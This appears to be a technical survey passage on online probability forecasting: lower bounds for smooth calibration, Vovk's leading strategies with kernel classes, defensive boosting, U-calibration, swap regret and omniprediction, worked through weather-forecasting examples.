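Fair coin tosses force an ordinary calibration error of order $\sqrt T$, but Qiao and Zheng showed that the smooth error can be much smaller. After a surplus of wet days, a forecaster can state slightly more than 1/2 until the surplus disappears. These adjustments are small enough that the smooth error grows only like a power of $\ln T$. Qiao and Zheng used a more elaborate opponent to prove a lower bound of order $T^{1/3}$, which was still the best known when *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) surveyed the rates.

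In November 2026, Ji and Gu closed the gap with an opponent that makes the forecaster's adjustments add to its error. The opponent raises the chance of rain in proportion to the surplus of wet days over the sum of the forecasts, and lowers it after a shortage. With $T=10{,}000$ days, for example, a surplus of 10 makes the chance of rain 0.575. To reduce the surplus, the forecaster has to forecast a higher chance than that. Its high forecasts then come with too little rain and its low forecasts with too much, which the function $h(p)=\tfrac12-p$ detects. If the forecaster doesn't adjust enough, the surplus or shortage is likely to reach $\sqrt T/3$. The opponent then makes every remaining day wet after a surplus, or dry after a shortage, so the surplus or shortage can't shrink. Either way, the expected smooth error is at least $9\sqrt T/155\approx0.058\sqrt T$. Anyone who knows the forecaster's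 method can choose a sequence before the first day that forces at least this expected error.

The table compares the best guarantees and lower bounds for a million days. The figures for ordinary calibration omit constant factors, and its lower bound comes from Dagan and colleagues, who improved on Qiao and Valiant's.

| Measure | Best guarantee | Value | Lower bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
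| Ordinary calibration error | $T^{0.663}$, randomized | 9,498 | $T^{0.544}$ | 1,834 |
| Smooth calibration error | $0.82\sqrt T$, deterministic | 816 | $0.058\sqrt T$ | 58 |
| Distance to calibration | $2\sqrt T+1$, deterministic | 2,001 | $0.029\sqrt T$ | 29 |

For the two smooth measures, only the constants remain open.

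## Competing with all continuous prediction rules

Forecasts can have small smooth calibration error and still be poor. When wet and dry days alternate, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated but has no resolution, because its errors don't average out on the odd-numbered days alone. A forecaster with both calibration and resolution has low regret relative to a very large class of predictors, and the proof is a few lines of algebra.

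### Splitting the regret in two

When the previous section compared the forecaster's squared error with Pattern's, it dropped the squared distance between their forecasts, which could only lower the regret. If we keep that term and add up $T$ days, we get, for any predictor $f$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-y_t)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-f_t)^2-\sum_{t=1}^{T}(f_t-y_t)^2=2\sum_{t=1}^{T}(f_t-p_t)(y_t-p_t).$$

The left-hand side is the regret plus the total squared distance. Since $2(f_t-p_t)$ equals $(1-2p_t)-(1-2f_t)$, the right-hand side is

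$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-2p_t)(y_t-p_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-2f_t)(y_t-p_t).$$

The first sum weights each error by a function of the forecast, so calibration keeps it small. Resolution keeps the second sum small, because the weights there are a function of the information the predictor uses.

Weather that alternates between wet and dry days shows why the forecaster must keep both sums small. If the forecaster always states 0.5, the first sum is zero. But against a predictor that states 1 on wet days and 0 on dry ones, the second sum falls by 0.5 a day, and the regret grows by 0.25 a day. If the forecaster instead copies yesterday's weather, its errors alternate between +1 and −1, so the second sum stays small for every constant predictor. However, the first sum grows by 1 a day, because it rains after every forecast of 0 and stays dry after every forecast of 1. The forecaster's regret against a constant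 forecast of 0.5 then grows by 0.75 a day.

Low regret requires much less than full calibration, since the first sum involves only the function $1-2p$. A forecaster can therefore keep the regret to order $\sqrt T$, although nobody can guarantee an ordinary calibration error that small. As described in the previous section, a forecaster can also pass calibration and resolution tests separately and still fail when it gives particular forecasts on particular kinds of day. Vovk points out in *Competitive on-line learning with a convex loss function* that such failures don't affect the regret, because neither sum has weights that depend on the forecast and the information together.

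### A bound for kernel classes

Let $x_t$ be the information on day $t$, and let each predictor be a function $f(x)$. Let $K$ be a kernel on this information, and let $c^2$ be the largest value of $K(x,x)$. The number $c$ is the *embedding constant*, and every function with norm 1 in the kernel class has absolute value at most $c$.

The forecaster runs K29* with the kernel $(1-2p)(1-2p')+K(x,x')$, which controls both sums at once. This kernel's largest value is at most $c^2+1$. By the error bound for K29*, the first sum is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{c^2+1}\,\sqrt T$ in size, and the second is at most $\|1-2f\|$ times that. Together they give a theorem that Vovk, in *Leading strategies in competitive on-line prediction*, proved in 2006:

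$$\left|\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-y_t)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-f_t)^2-\sum_{t=1}^{T}(f_t-y_t)^2\right|\le\frac{\sqrt{c^2+1}}{2}\bigl(\|1-2f\|+1\bigr)\sqrt T.$$

The bound holds for every sequence, every $T$ and every predictor $f$ for which $1-2f$ is in the kernel class. With an embedding constant of 1 and a norm of 3, the right-hand side is $2.83\sqrt T$. Over 100 days this is 0.28 a day, which is useless because a forecaster can keep the loss to 0.25 a day by always forecasting 1/2. Over 10,000 days it is 0.028 a day.

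To see what a norm of 3 allows, measure air pressure on a scale from 0 to 1 and use the kernel $e^{-|x-x'|}$, whose embedding constant is 1. The squared norm of a function $g$ is then half the integral of $g^2+(g')^2$ over the whole line, so steep functions have large norms. Suppose a predictor gives rain a probability of 0.9 at low pressure and 0.1 at high pressure, with a straight-line fall across a band in the middle. (Outside the scale, where no reading ever lies, let its forecast return gradually to 1/2, which keeps the norm finite.)

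| Width of the band | Norm of $1-2f$ | Bound per day after 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.017 |
| 0.16 | 3.0 | 0.028 |
| 0.01 | 11.4 | 0.087 |
| 0.0001 | 113 | 0.81 |

The forecaster doesn't have to choose a width. The same forecasts satisfy all four bounds, and the gentlest rules get the best ones.

Vovk's earlier paper on convex losses has a slightly better constant for the regret alone, $2\sqrt T$ when the norm is 3. The improvement comes from the factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ in the bound for K29*. This factor is small for forecasts near 0 or 1, and the weight $1-2p_t$ is small for forecasts near 1/2, so the two are never large together.

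Vovk proves in *On-line regression competitive with reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that no method can do much better. Suppose the information is so different every day that the kernel between any two days is zero, and an opponent makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. The forecaster then loses at least 0.25 a day. A predictor with norm 3 can move its forecast from 1/2 towards the right answer by $1.5/\sqrt T$ every day, which is 0.015 over 10,000 days, and its total loss is then lower than the forecaster's by at least about 148. In general the gap is at least $1.5\sqrt T-2.25$, compared with the upper bound of $2\sqrt T$. The ratio of the gap to the upper bound approaches 1 for predictors with larger norms on long enough records.

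The opponent in this argument keeps the best predictor's loss high. When a predictor does very well, another version of the algorithm has a better guarantee. If a predictor with norm 3 has a total loss of 100 over 10,000 days, the algorithm's regret relative to it is at most 75 instead of 283. If the predictor is perfect, the regret never exceeds 32.

### Master and leading strategies

Vovk calls a forecaster a *master strategy* if it never does much worse than any predictor in the class with a moderate norm. The theorem above is stronger, because it includes the squared distance and bounds the difference from above and below. It describes a *leading strategy*, for which a rival's excess loss is approximately its squared distance from the leader. Suppose the leader loses an average of 0.20 a day over 10,000 days, and a rival with norm 3 has an average squared distance of 0.04 from it. The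 rival's average loss must be within 0.028 of 0.24. We can estimate the rival's excess loss from the two sets of forecasts, without knowing the weather.

Steady and Pattern show the difference between a master and a leader. When wet, wet, dry weather repeats, the defensive forecaster from the previous section soon forecasts almost exactly 1 on wet days and 0 on dry ones. Pattern forecasts 0.9 and 0.1, so its squared distance from these forecasts and its excess loss are both 0.01 a day. For Steady, both are 0.223.

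The aggregating algorithm with Steady and Pattern as its list is a master strategy, and on this weather its forecasts converge to Pattern's. The average squared distance between Steady's forecasts and the algorithm's is 0.147 a day, but Steady's excess loss is 0.213. The aggregating algorithm is therefore not a leading strategy, even for the two predictors on its list. Pattern's forecasts are too cautious, and an average of Steady and Pattern can't correct this.

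For log loss, the KL divergence of the rival's forecast from the leader's replaces the squared distance, and the bound becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{c^2+1.8}}{2}\left(\left\|\ln\frac{f}{1-f}\right\|+1\right)\sqrt T.$$

The norm now measures the predictor's log-odds, whose magnitude grows without limit as its forecasts approach 0 or 1. With an embedding constant of 1 and a norm of 3, the bound is $3.35\sqrt T$.

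Master strategies exist for many other losses, including absolute error. Vovk finds leading strategies only for strictly proper scoring rules and Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes squared error and KL divergence. He leaves open whether leading strategies exist for any other losses, and whether methods other than defensive forecasting can produce them.

### Why successful predictors agree

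*Jeffreys's law*, named by Dawid, is the principle that two successful predictors of the same outcomes make similar forecasts. The theorem on leading strategies makes this precise by showing that a rival's total squared distance from the leader is at most its excess loss plus the bound. If a rival with norm 3 does no worse than the leader over a million days, the total is at most 2,830, so the root-mean-square gap between their forecasts is at most 0.053.

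Two rivals must also agree with each other if both do as well as a master strategy. The proof compares them with a third predictor, which always states the average of their forecasts $f$ and $g$:

$$\left(\frac{f+g}{2}-y\right)^2=\frac{(f-y)^2+(g-y)^2}{2}-\left(\frac{f-g}{2}\right)^2.$$

If $f$ and $g$ differ by 0.2 every day, the third predictor's daily loss is 0.01 below the average of theirs. Its norm is no larger than the larger of theirs, so the master strategy's regret bound applies to it as well. With norms of 3 and a regret bound of $2.83\sqrt T$, two predictors that differ this much can both do as well as the master strategy for at most 80,000 days.

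Earlier versions of the law, including Dawid's theorem that calibrated forecasts agree under enough checking rules, use statistical tests to evaluate forecasts. This version depends only on the forecasts' losses, so it also applies to people who want a good score and make no claim about the true probabilities.

The forecaster does not need to assume that a process in the class generates the weather. If one does, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far sums of random errors are likely to stray from zero, shows that the true probabilities also behave like a leading strategy, with a bound of $3.26\sqrt T$ that holds with probability at least 99%. If the true process has norm 3, adding this bound to the one for the forecasts shows that the forecasts and the true probabilities typically differ by at most 0.055 over a million days.

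### From kernel classes to continuous rules

A kernel class contains only functions with finite norm, but these functions can approximate many others. A kernel is *universal* if, on any closed and bounded range of information, functions in its class can approximate every continuous function as closely as we like. The kernel $e^{-|x-x'|}$ is universal, and so is the Gaussian kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2/\sigma^2}$ for any width $\sigma$. Vovk calls the Gaussian result somewhat counterintuitive, since for a large $\sigma$ we might expect the class to contain only functions that are nearly straight over short distances.

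With a universal kernel, the forecaster competes with every continuous rule. For any such rule, the kernel class contains a function that never differs from it by more than 0.001, so their Brier scores differ by at most 0.002 a day. The forecaster's average regret to that function goes to zero, so its long-run average regret to the original rule is at most 0.002. The same argument works with arbitrarily close functions, so the long-run average regret is at most zero. Vovk calls a forecaster with this property *universally consistent*. The argument gives no rate that covers all continuous rules, because closer approximations may need much larger norms.

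The information can include the outcomes and air pressures of the last $k$ days. Past outcomes can only be 0 or 1, so any rule based on the last $k$ outcomes alone, such as Pattern, counts as continuous. To cover all memory lengths, Vovk lists countably many rules that come close to every continuous rule with limited memory, and uses the $n$th rule, multiplied by $2^{-n}$, as the $n$th feature. The resulting forecaster is a leading strategy for the whole class in the limit. For any rule in the class, the forecaster's average loss plus its average squared distance from the rule, minus the rule's average loss, goes to zero.

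This construction is far too slow to be practical. The 20th rule can have a norm of about a million, and the bound on the average regret to it falls below 0.01 only after about $4\times10^{15}$ days. If the aggregating algorithm used the same list with a starting weight of $2^{-20}$ on that rule, its total regret to the rule would never exceed 6.9. Averaging the list is therefore better for regret alone. Defensive forecasting adds the leading property, and a kernel with a simple formula avoids running the rules one by one.

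Some continuous rules are too irregular for the usual kernel classes. The path of a particle in Brownian motion, for instance, is continuous but has no slope anywhere. For certain larger classes, which have a norm but no inner product, Vovk proves a bound that grows like $T^{1-1/p}$. The number $p$ depends on the shape of the set of functions with norm at most 1. It is 2 for kernel classes, and larger values allow more irregular functions. With the same embedding constant and norm as before, the bound is $56.6\,T^{1-1/p}$. At $p=4$, the average bound per day falls below 0.1 after about 100 billion days.

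### A rule with a jump

As the band in the pressure example narrows, the norm of the rule grows without limit. A rule that jumps from one forecast to another has no finite norm. No choice of kernel solves this problem, because for any deterministic forecaster, an opponent who chooses both the pressure and the weather can make some rule with a single jump predict well while the forecaster predicts poorly.

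The pressure starts at 0.5. If the forecaster gives rain a probability of at least 1/2 on day $n$, the day stays dry and the pressure then falls by $1/3^n$. Otherwise it rains and the pressure then rises by $1/3^n$. Suppose the first three forecasts are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3:

| Day | Pressure | Forecast | Weather | Change in pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.7 | dry | −0.333 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.6 | dry | −0.111 |
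| 3 | 0.056 | 0.3 | wet | +0.037 |
| 4 | 0.093 | | | |

All the changes after day $n$ add up to at most half the change on day $n$. The pressure therefore stays below that day's level after a dry day and above it after a wet day. It converges to a value, here between 0.074 and 0.111, that is below the pressure on every dry day and above the pressure on every wet day. A rule that forecasts rain below this value and dry weather above it is perfect, while the forecaster loses at least 0.25 a day.

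No continuous rule can exploit this pattern. As the pressures approach their limit, a continuous rule's forecasts settle on a single number. If wet and dry days are about equally common, no constant forecast can beat 0.25 a day by much. The opponent also needs impossibly fine control of the pressure, since by day 20 the changes are below one three-billionth of the scale. Vovk defends the restriction to continuous rules by arguing that a predictor should be computable, which many people think requires continuity.

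The restriction to continuous rules is unnecessary when pairs of information and outcome are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. In 1977 Charles Stone proved that universally consistent methods exist in this setting, even when the rivals include discontinuous rules. Under mild conditions, a continuous rule can approximate any discontinuous one, differing from it only on a set of tiny probability. In the game, however, an opponent can choose every day's pressure from that set, where the two rules differ.

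The guarantee for the game still gives a result for independent data. Vovk averages the $T$ rules that the forecaster used over $T$ days, one for each day, into a single rule and bounds its expected Brier score on a new day. With an embedding constant of 1 and 10,000 days, this expected score exceeds that of any predictor with norm 3 by at most 0.061, with probability at least 99%.

### Why the whole past is too much information

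Letting $x_t$ be the entire record so far would cover rules with unlimited memory, but it would make the class too large to compete with. Records of 100 and 101 days are different inputs, and continuity doesn't connect a rule's forecasts after one with its forecasts after the other. So for any sequence of weather, some rule gives the right forecast every day, and we saw at the start that no forecaster can compete with all such rules. Using the date as information causes the same problem, because a rule can contain a separate forecast for each day.

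Universal consistency therefore requires the information to stay within a *compact* set, such as a closed and bounded range of numbers. Any infinite sequence of points in a compact set must cluster around some point, and a continuous rule gives nearly the same forecast at nearby points, so the forecaster can learn from days with similar information.

Vovk describes the information as a bottleneck through which the past must pass. A long record can pass through it if the outcomes, each 0 or 1, are written as the decimal digits of a number between 0 and 1, with the latest outcome first. Records that agree on the last ten days then give numbers that differ by less than a billionth. A continuous rule can use the whole record, but the distant past can affect its forecasts only slightly. Ryabko's replay processes, which no forecaster can match on every sequence, need an exact memory of how long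 ago the replay began. Vovk leaves open whether a condition weaker than compactness would be enough.

### Defensive Boosting

All these methods need a kernel or a list of rules. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, August 2026) uses an existing learning algorithm instead. *Boosting* means combining many weak predictors, each perhaps only slightly better than guessing, into a strong one. Each weak predictor is coded as a function $h(x)$ between −1 and 1, where −1 is a forecast of 0 and 1 is a forecast of 1. The benchmark class contains every forecast $(1+f)/2$ in which $f$ is a weighted sum of weak predictors and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most $\Lambda$.

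The algorithm, called the Defensive Booster, controls the same two sums as before. It keeps the errors uncorrelated with every weak predictor, which is resolution, and uncorrelated with the forecasts themselves, which is the one part of calibration that low regret requires. Each day has four steps:

1. A learning algorithm for the weak predictors outputs a number $\hat h$ between −1 and 1, chosen to track the weak predictor that correlates best with the forecaster's errors.
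2. A second, much simpler learner outputs a number $\theta$ between −1 and 1, which tracks the correlation between the errors and the forecasts. A third sets weights $a$ and $b$, which add up to 1.
3. The forecaster finds the $\mu$ between −1 and 1 at which $a\hat h+b\theta\mu=0$, and states $p=(1+\mu)/2$. If there is no such $\mu$, it states 1 when the expression is always positive and 0 when it is always negative.
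4. After the outcome, all three learners update on the error.

For example, with $\hat h=0.3$, $\theta=-0.5$ and equal weights, $\mu$ is 0.6 and the forecast is 0.8. The third step is the defensive one because it ensures the combined bet on the error can't make a profit, whatever the outcome.

On every sequence, the Defensive Booster's average Brier score exceeds that of the best member of the benchmark class by at most order $\Lambda/\sqrt T$. If some member is perfect, the excess falls to order $1/T$. Online gradient boosting, an earlier method, has a guarantee of the same order in $T$, but it typically maintains about a hundred copies of the weak learner, while the Defensive Booster needs only one.

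The forecaster has a second guarantee, for cases in which no weighted sum has a good Brier score but a majority vote classifies well. Each day gets a weight between 0 and 1, and outcomes are coded as 1 and −1. A weak predictor's *edge* is the absolute value of the weighted average of its forecast times the outcome. For example, a predictor that always forecasts 1 or −1 and is right 58% of the time has an edge of 0.16 under equal weights. Suppose that, for every choice of weights that average at least $\rho$, some weak predictor has an edge of at least $\gamma$. Noarov and Roth prove that the forecaster's average absolute error is then at most $\rho$, once $T$ is large enough compared with $1/(\gamma^2\rho)$.

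The proof gives day $t$ the weight $|y_t-p_t|$, the size of the forecaster's error, so the weight times the coded outcome is exactly $y_t-p_t$. Resolution keeps the errors $y_t-p_t$ nearly uncorrelated with every weak predictor, so no weak predictor has much of an edge under these weights. If the average error stayed above $\rho$, this would contradict the assumption.

Noarov and Roth tested this guarantee on a simulated series of 3,000 outcomes with 100 hidden rules. All the rules were right on half the steps and exactly 58 were right on the other half, so a majority vote was always correct. No fixed weighted sum of the rules could have a Brier score below 0.086, because weights large enough to give confident forecasts on the close votes overshoot on the unanimous ones. The Defensive Booster averaged 0.0018, the best score of the methods compared. The theorem doesn't explain this result,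 because with an edge of 0.16 and 3,000 steps, its bound on the error is at least 0.83, even for an ideal learner.

They also ran the algorithms on four real series in their recorded order, with settings fixed in advance. The table below shows average Brier scores. Each ensemble contains 100 weak learners, and the combination averages four ensembles, with weights based on their Brier scores.

| Series | One weak learner, no boosting | Best ensemble | Combination of four ensembles | Defensive Booster |
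|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers' deposits | 0.0845 | 0.0791 | 0.0790 | 0.0800 |
| Electricity price movements | 0.1957 | 0.1007 | 0.1006 | 0.0772 |
| Flight delays | 0.2190 | 0.2094 | 0.2094 | 0.2094 |
| Office occupancy | 0.0396 | 0.0103 | 0.0101 | 0.0071 |

The Defensive Booster was clearly best on two of the four series, electricity prices and office occupancy, about level on one and slightly behind on the other. The ensembles took 20 to 66 times as long per step. The theorems don't guarantee an advantage as large as the one on those two series, and four series are too few to show how often it would recur.

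A second version provides both guarantees simultaneously on every interval of steps, up to logarithmic factors, so good performance in one period can't make up for poor performance later. Although it ran 16 to 20 weak learners on the real series, it was 3 to 10 times faster than the ensembles. It had lower errors than the basic version on every series except the bank's.

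## One forecast for every decision-maker

Most of the guarantees so far apply to a single score, usually the Brier score or log loss. People who use a forecast care about the consequences of their own mistakes, which differ from person to person. A forecaster with a good Brier score can therefore lead some of them to poor decisions.

### The umbrella seller and the farmer

Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100. A forecaster states only 0 or 1, and is right on 40 of the wet days and 40 of the dry ones. Its total Brier score is 20, better than the 25 for a constant forecast of 1/2.

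An umbrella seller loses \$5 by setting up a stall on a dry day, and \$5 in missed sales by staying at home on a wet one. The seller therefore sets up the stall when the chance of rain is at least 1/2. A farmer with hay in the field loses \$1 of labour by covering it on a dry day, and \$9 of hay by leaving it uncovered on a wet one. The farmer covers the hay when the chance of rain is at least 0.1. Here are their losses over the 100 days:

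| Forecasts they follow | Umbrella seller | Farmer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, right on 80 days | \$100 | \$100 |
| 1/2 every day | \$250 | \$50 |

The forecasts with the better Brier score cost the farmer twice as much. After a forecast of 0 it still rains one day in five, and each time the rain spoils \$9 of hay. If the forecaster stated 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the farmer would cover the hay every day and lose \$50. The seller would still lose \$100.

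Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, give an example of this kind and prove that the same problem arises with every bounded proper scoring rule. For any such rule, some forecasts do as well as the best constant forecast under that rule, but some user who follows them has regret that grows in proportion to time.

### Why thresholds are enough

We can describe users like these by a threshold $v$. They take a precaution when the forecast is at least $v$. An unneeded precaution costs them $v$, and being unprepared for rain costs them $1-v$:

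$$\lambda_v(p,0)=\begin{cases}v&\text{if }p\ge v\\0&\text{if }p<v\end{cases}\qquad \lambda_v(p,1)=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }p\ge v\\1-v&\text{if }p<v\end{cases}$$

This is called a *V-shaped loss* because, when the forecast is right, the graph of its expected value is two straight lines that meet at $v$. In units of \$10, the seller has $v=0.5$ and the farmer has $v=0.1$.

The Brier score is twice the average of these losses over all thresholds:

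$$(p-y)^2=2\int_0^1\lambda_v(p,y)\,dv.$$

A good Brier score therefore means that users do well on average, though some may still do badly. In the example, the forecasts help everyone with a threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 and hurt everyone outside that range. Log loss is also a weighted sum over thresholds, with weight $1/(v(1-v))$, so it gives more weight to users with thresholds near 0 or 1.

Other users may have more than two actions. Suppose they always *best respond*, meaning they choose the action that would have the lowest expected loss if the forecast were right. Their loss is then a proper scoring rule, because no other forecast leads them to a better action than the true probability does. The expected loss of each action is a straight line as a function of the probability of rain. Users who best respond to the true probability always get the lowest line, so the graph of their expected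 loss consists of straight pieces with corners where the best action changes. Each corner contributes one V-shaped loss, and the user's loss is the sum of these plus a term that doesn't depend on the forecast.

For losses between 0 and 1, the weights in this sum total at most 2. Regret adds up in the same way, so if every threshold user has regret at most $R$, every user has regret at most $2R$.

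### U-calibration

Kleinberg and colleagues define the *U-calibration error* of a record as its largest regret relative to the best constant forecast under any bounded proper scoring rule. The best constant is the same for every user because, under any proper rule, it is the observed frequency of rain.

Calibrated forecasts have low U-calibration error, but uncalibrated ones can too. Suppose it rains for 500 days and then stays dry for 500, and the forecaster states the share of wet days so far, starting at 1. The forecasts stay at 1 while it rains and then fall slowly to 1/2. The calibration error is about 347, because nearly every forecast in the dry spell is different and all of them are at least 1/2. Yet no user has noticeable regret. For example, a user with threshold 0.8 takes unneeded precautions on about 125 dry days, for a loss of 100. With a constant forecast of 1/2, this user would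 never take precautions and would be unprepared on 500 wet days, also for a loss of 100.

Like every deterministic forecaster, the running average fails on some sequences. On Dawid's sequence, where it rains exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, the umbrella seller is wrong every day. One of two fixed policies, always setting up the stall or always staying at home, would be right on at least half of the days.

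Kleinberg and colleagues therefore add randomness to the running average. Their algorithm, ForecastHedge, draws the forecast for day $t$ of $T$ so that, for every $v$ below 1,

$$\Pr(p_t\le v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(t-1)(v-\bar y)/\sqrt T}},$$

where $\bar y$ is the share of wet days so far. With $T=10{,}000$, for example, after 1,000 days of which 30% were wet, the forecast is within 0.1 of 0.3 with probability 0.76.

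A user with threshold $v$ only needs to know which side of $v$ the forecast is on. The formula makes that user take each action with the same probability as if they ran exponential weights on their own losses. A single random draw does this for all thresholds at once. The expected U-calibration error is of order $\sqrt T$, which no forecaster can achieve for ordinary calibration error. Even a forecaster designed only for the umbrella seller could not achieve a better order, so serving all such users at once increases the error by at most a constant factor.

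ForecastHedge does worse than necessary for some other users. In an unbroken dry spell of 10,000 days, it forecasts 1 with probability at least 0.119 on each of days 2 to 101, so its expected Brier total is at least 11.9, while the running average loses at most 1. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a different kind of noise avoids this. ForecastHedge starts with a lot of noise because its noise depends on the total length of the record. If we instead add noise with a typical size of about $1/\sqrt t$ on day $t$, its effect on the expected Brier score is about $1/t$ that day, or about $\ln T$ in total. Regret under the Brier score then grows only like $\ln T$, and regret under every other bounded proper rule still grows at most like $\sqrt T$.

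For events with $K$ possible outcomes, *Dirichlet Follow-the-Leader Closes the Gap in Simultaneous Multiclass U-Calibration* (2026) proves a regret bound of $4\sqrt{KT}$ for every bounded proper rule, and one that grows like $\ln T$ for smooth rules. These bounds hold for each rule separately. With two outcomes, ForecastHedge's guarantee is stronger because it limits the expected regret of whichever user turns out worst off.

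### Swap regret

Regret to a constant forecast asks whether a user should have taken the same action every day. A user might instead ask, "On all the days when I covered the hay, should I have left it uncovered?" *Swap regret* measures how much the user could have saved by replacing each action with another one in this way:

$$\max_{\phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\ell(a_t,y_t)-\ell(\phi(a_t),y_t)\bigr],$$

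where $a_t$ is the user's action on day $t$ and $\phi$ assigns a replacement to every action.

Calibrated forecasts keep swap regret small for every user who best responds to them. Take all the days with a forecast of $p$, and let $q$ be the share of them that were wet. If the share had been $p$, the user's action would have been the best one. For losses between 0 and 1, changing the share from $p$ to $q$ changes the average loss of any action by at most $|p-q|$. This can raise the loss of the user's action and lower that of a replacement, so switching to the replacement would reduce the average loss by at most $2|p-q|$ a day. Adding up these bounds over all the days gives a total swap regret of at most twice the calibration error.

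The running average in the previous example has large swap regret for some users. Suppose a farmer's best response to forecasts between 0.6 and 0.8 is to cover half of the hay. The farmer covers half on about 208 days, all of them dry, and would have saved money by leaving it all uncovered.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a converse, that if forecasts are miscalibrated, some user has swap regret. A user whose loss is the Brier score has swap regret of exactly $(p-q)^2$ per day on the days with forecast $p$, where $q$ is the fraction of those days on which the event happens. They suggest that this matters most when the event is another person's choice, since an opponent can exploit a player with swap regret. For the weather, they see no obvious benefit of calibration over U-calibration.

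Small miscalibrations hurt users much less than the calibration error suggests. If the forecasts on a million days are all off by 0.01, the calibration error is 10,000, but the Brier user's swap regret is only 100. Miscalibration hurts a threshold user only on days when their threshold lies between the forecast and the true frequency. In 2024 Hu and Wu used this gap between calibration error and swap regret to keep every user's swap regret at order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

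Checking a finite record for swap regret is harder. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the true chance of rain varies evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and the forecaster states it exactly. Every forecast is different, so a replacement rule chosen afterwards can turn each one into the actual outcome. The Brier user then seems to have a swap regret of at least 1/9 a day, however long the record. The paper suggests that users round forecasts before acting on them. Each rounded value then covers many days, so a calibrated forecaster's measured error shrinks as the record grows.

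### Several events and changing losses

Some decisions depend on more than one event, such as rain in two cities. Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret*, group forecasts by the action they lead a user to take. The user's swap regret is small if the forecast errors average out within each group. With two cities, each group is a polygon. The forecaster doesn't know these polygons, but any polygon can be cut into triangles, so it is enough for the errors to average out on every triangle. For users with $k$ actions, the swap regret is then of order $\sqrt{kT\ln T}$, and the running time is polynomial in $T$. The previous method took exponential time and had a bound of order $kT^{5/8}$, up to logarithmic factors.

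With more cities, the triangles become higher-dimensional shapes, and the number of pieces grows quickly. A second algorithm has a bound of order $d\sqrt{kT\ln T}$ for $d$ cities, but it must be given $k$ and keeps track of about $T^{kd^2}$ ways of dividing up the possible forecasts. For three cities, three actions and 1,000 days, that is about $10^{81}$ ways.

Hu, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses*, let an opponent choose a new loss every day. Each loss must be convex and can't change by more than the forecast does. Over $T$ days, their algorithm reduces the swap regret from about $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt T\ln T$, ignoring constants, and runs in polynomial time. It can be used to forecast the median of a quantity such as the day's rainfall.

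The forecaster has to balance rounding error against luck, as in Hart's calibration proof, but here no single grid is good enough. A fine grid is better when the best forecast is clear, and a coarse one is better when two distant values are almost equally good, so the algorithm uses several grids at once.

### Multicalibration and omniprediction

U-calibration compares the forecaster only with constant forecasts. A farmer with a barometer has better alternatives, such as covering the hay whenever the pressure is low. To compete with rules like this, the forecaster must also use the information $x_t$.

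One approach is to require calibration on many overlapping groups of days, such as days with low pressure, days in March, and days after rain. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced this idea in 2018 as *multicalibration*, to make predictions fair to many groups of people. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, define it with a class of tests $h(x,p)$. For every test in the class, the expected value of

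$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}h(x_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t)$$

must grow more slowly than $T$. K29, from the section on defensive forecasting, satisfies this for all functions in its kernel class.

Multicalibration can achieve *omniprediction*, a goal that Gopalan and colleagues introduced in 2022. The definition uses a family of losses and a class of rules that choose actions from the information. A forecaster is an omnipredictor if every user with a loss in the family does almost as well as the best rule in the class for that loss by choosing the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast. The user needs no data to turn the forecast into an action.

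*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) gives a three-step proof. The proof compares the actual weather with simulated weather, in which it rains on day $t$ with probability $p_t$. Suppose the farmer follows the forecasts, and the rival rule covers the hay when the pressure is low.

1. The farmer's actual average loss is close to the average loss in the simulated weather. Say it is at most 2 cents a day higher.
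2. In the simulated weather the forecasts are the true probabilities, so the farmer's best responses are optimal. The barometer rule can't do better there.
3. The barometer rule's loss in the simulated weather is close to its actual loss, say at most 2 cents a day higher.

The farmer therefore loses at most 4 cents a day more than the barometer rule. The same argument works for any user and rule that satisfy steps 1 and 3.

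To see what those steps require, take a day on which the user chooses action $a$. By the identity behind Perdomo and Recht's lemma on outcomes that look drawn from the forecasts, the actual loss minus the expected simulated loss is

$$\bigl(\ell(a,1)-\ell(a,0)\bigr)(y_t-p_t).$$

For the farmer, the bracket is −1 on days when the hay is covered and 9 on other days. In step 1, the bracket depends only on whether the forecast is at least 0.1. The step holds if the errors average out on days with forecasts of at least 0.1 and also on days with lower forecasts, which is a weak form of calibration. In step 3, the bracket depends on the pressure, so the errors must average out on low-pressure days and also on other days. This is resolution in Vovk's sense, which the omniprediction literature calls *multiaccuracy*. The same two conditions gave low Brier regret in the previous section, and here they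 are adapted to the user's loss.

Omniprediction therefore doesn't need full multicalibration. Okoroafor and colleagues replace ordinary calibration with *proper calibration*, which only requires that, for every threshold, the errors average out over all the days with forecasts above it. This is enough for step 1 with any bounded loss.

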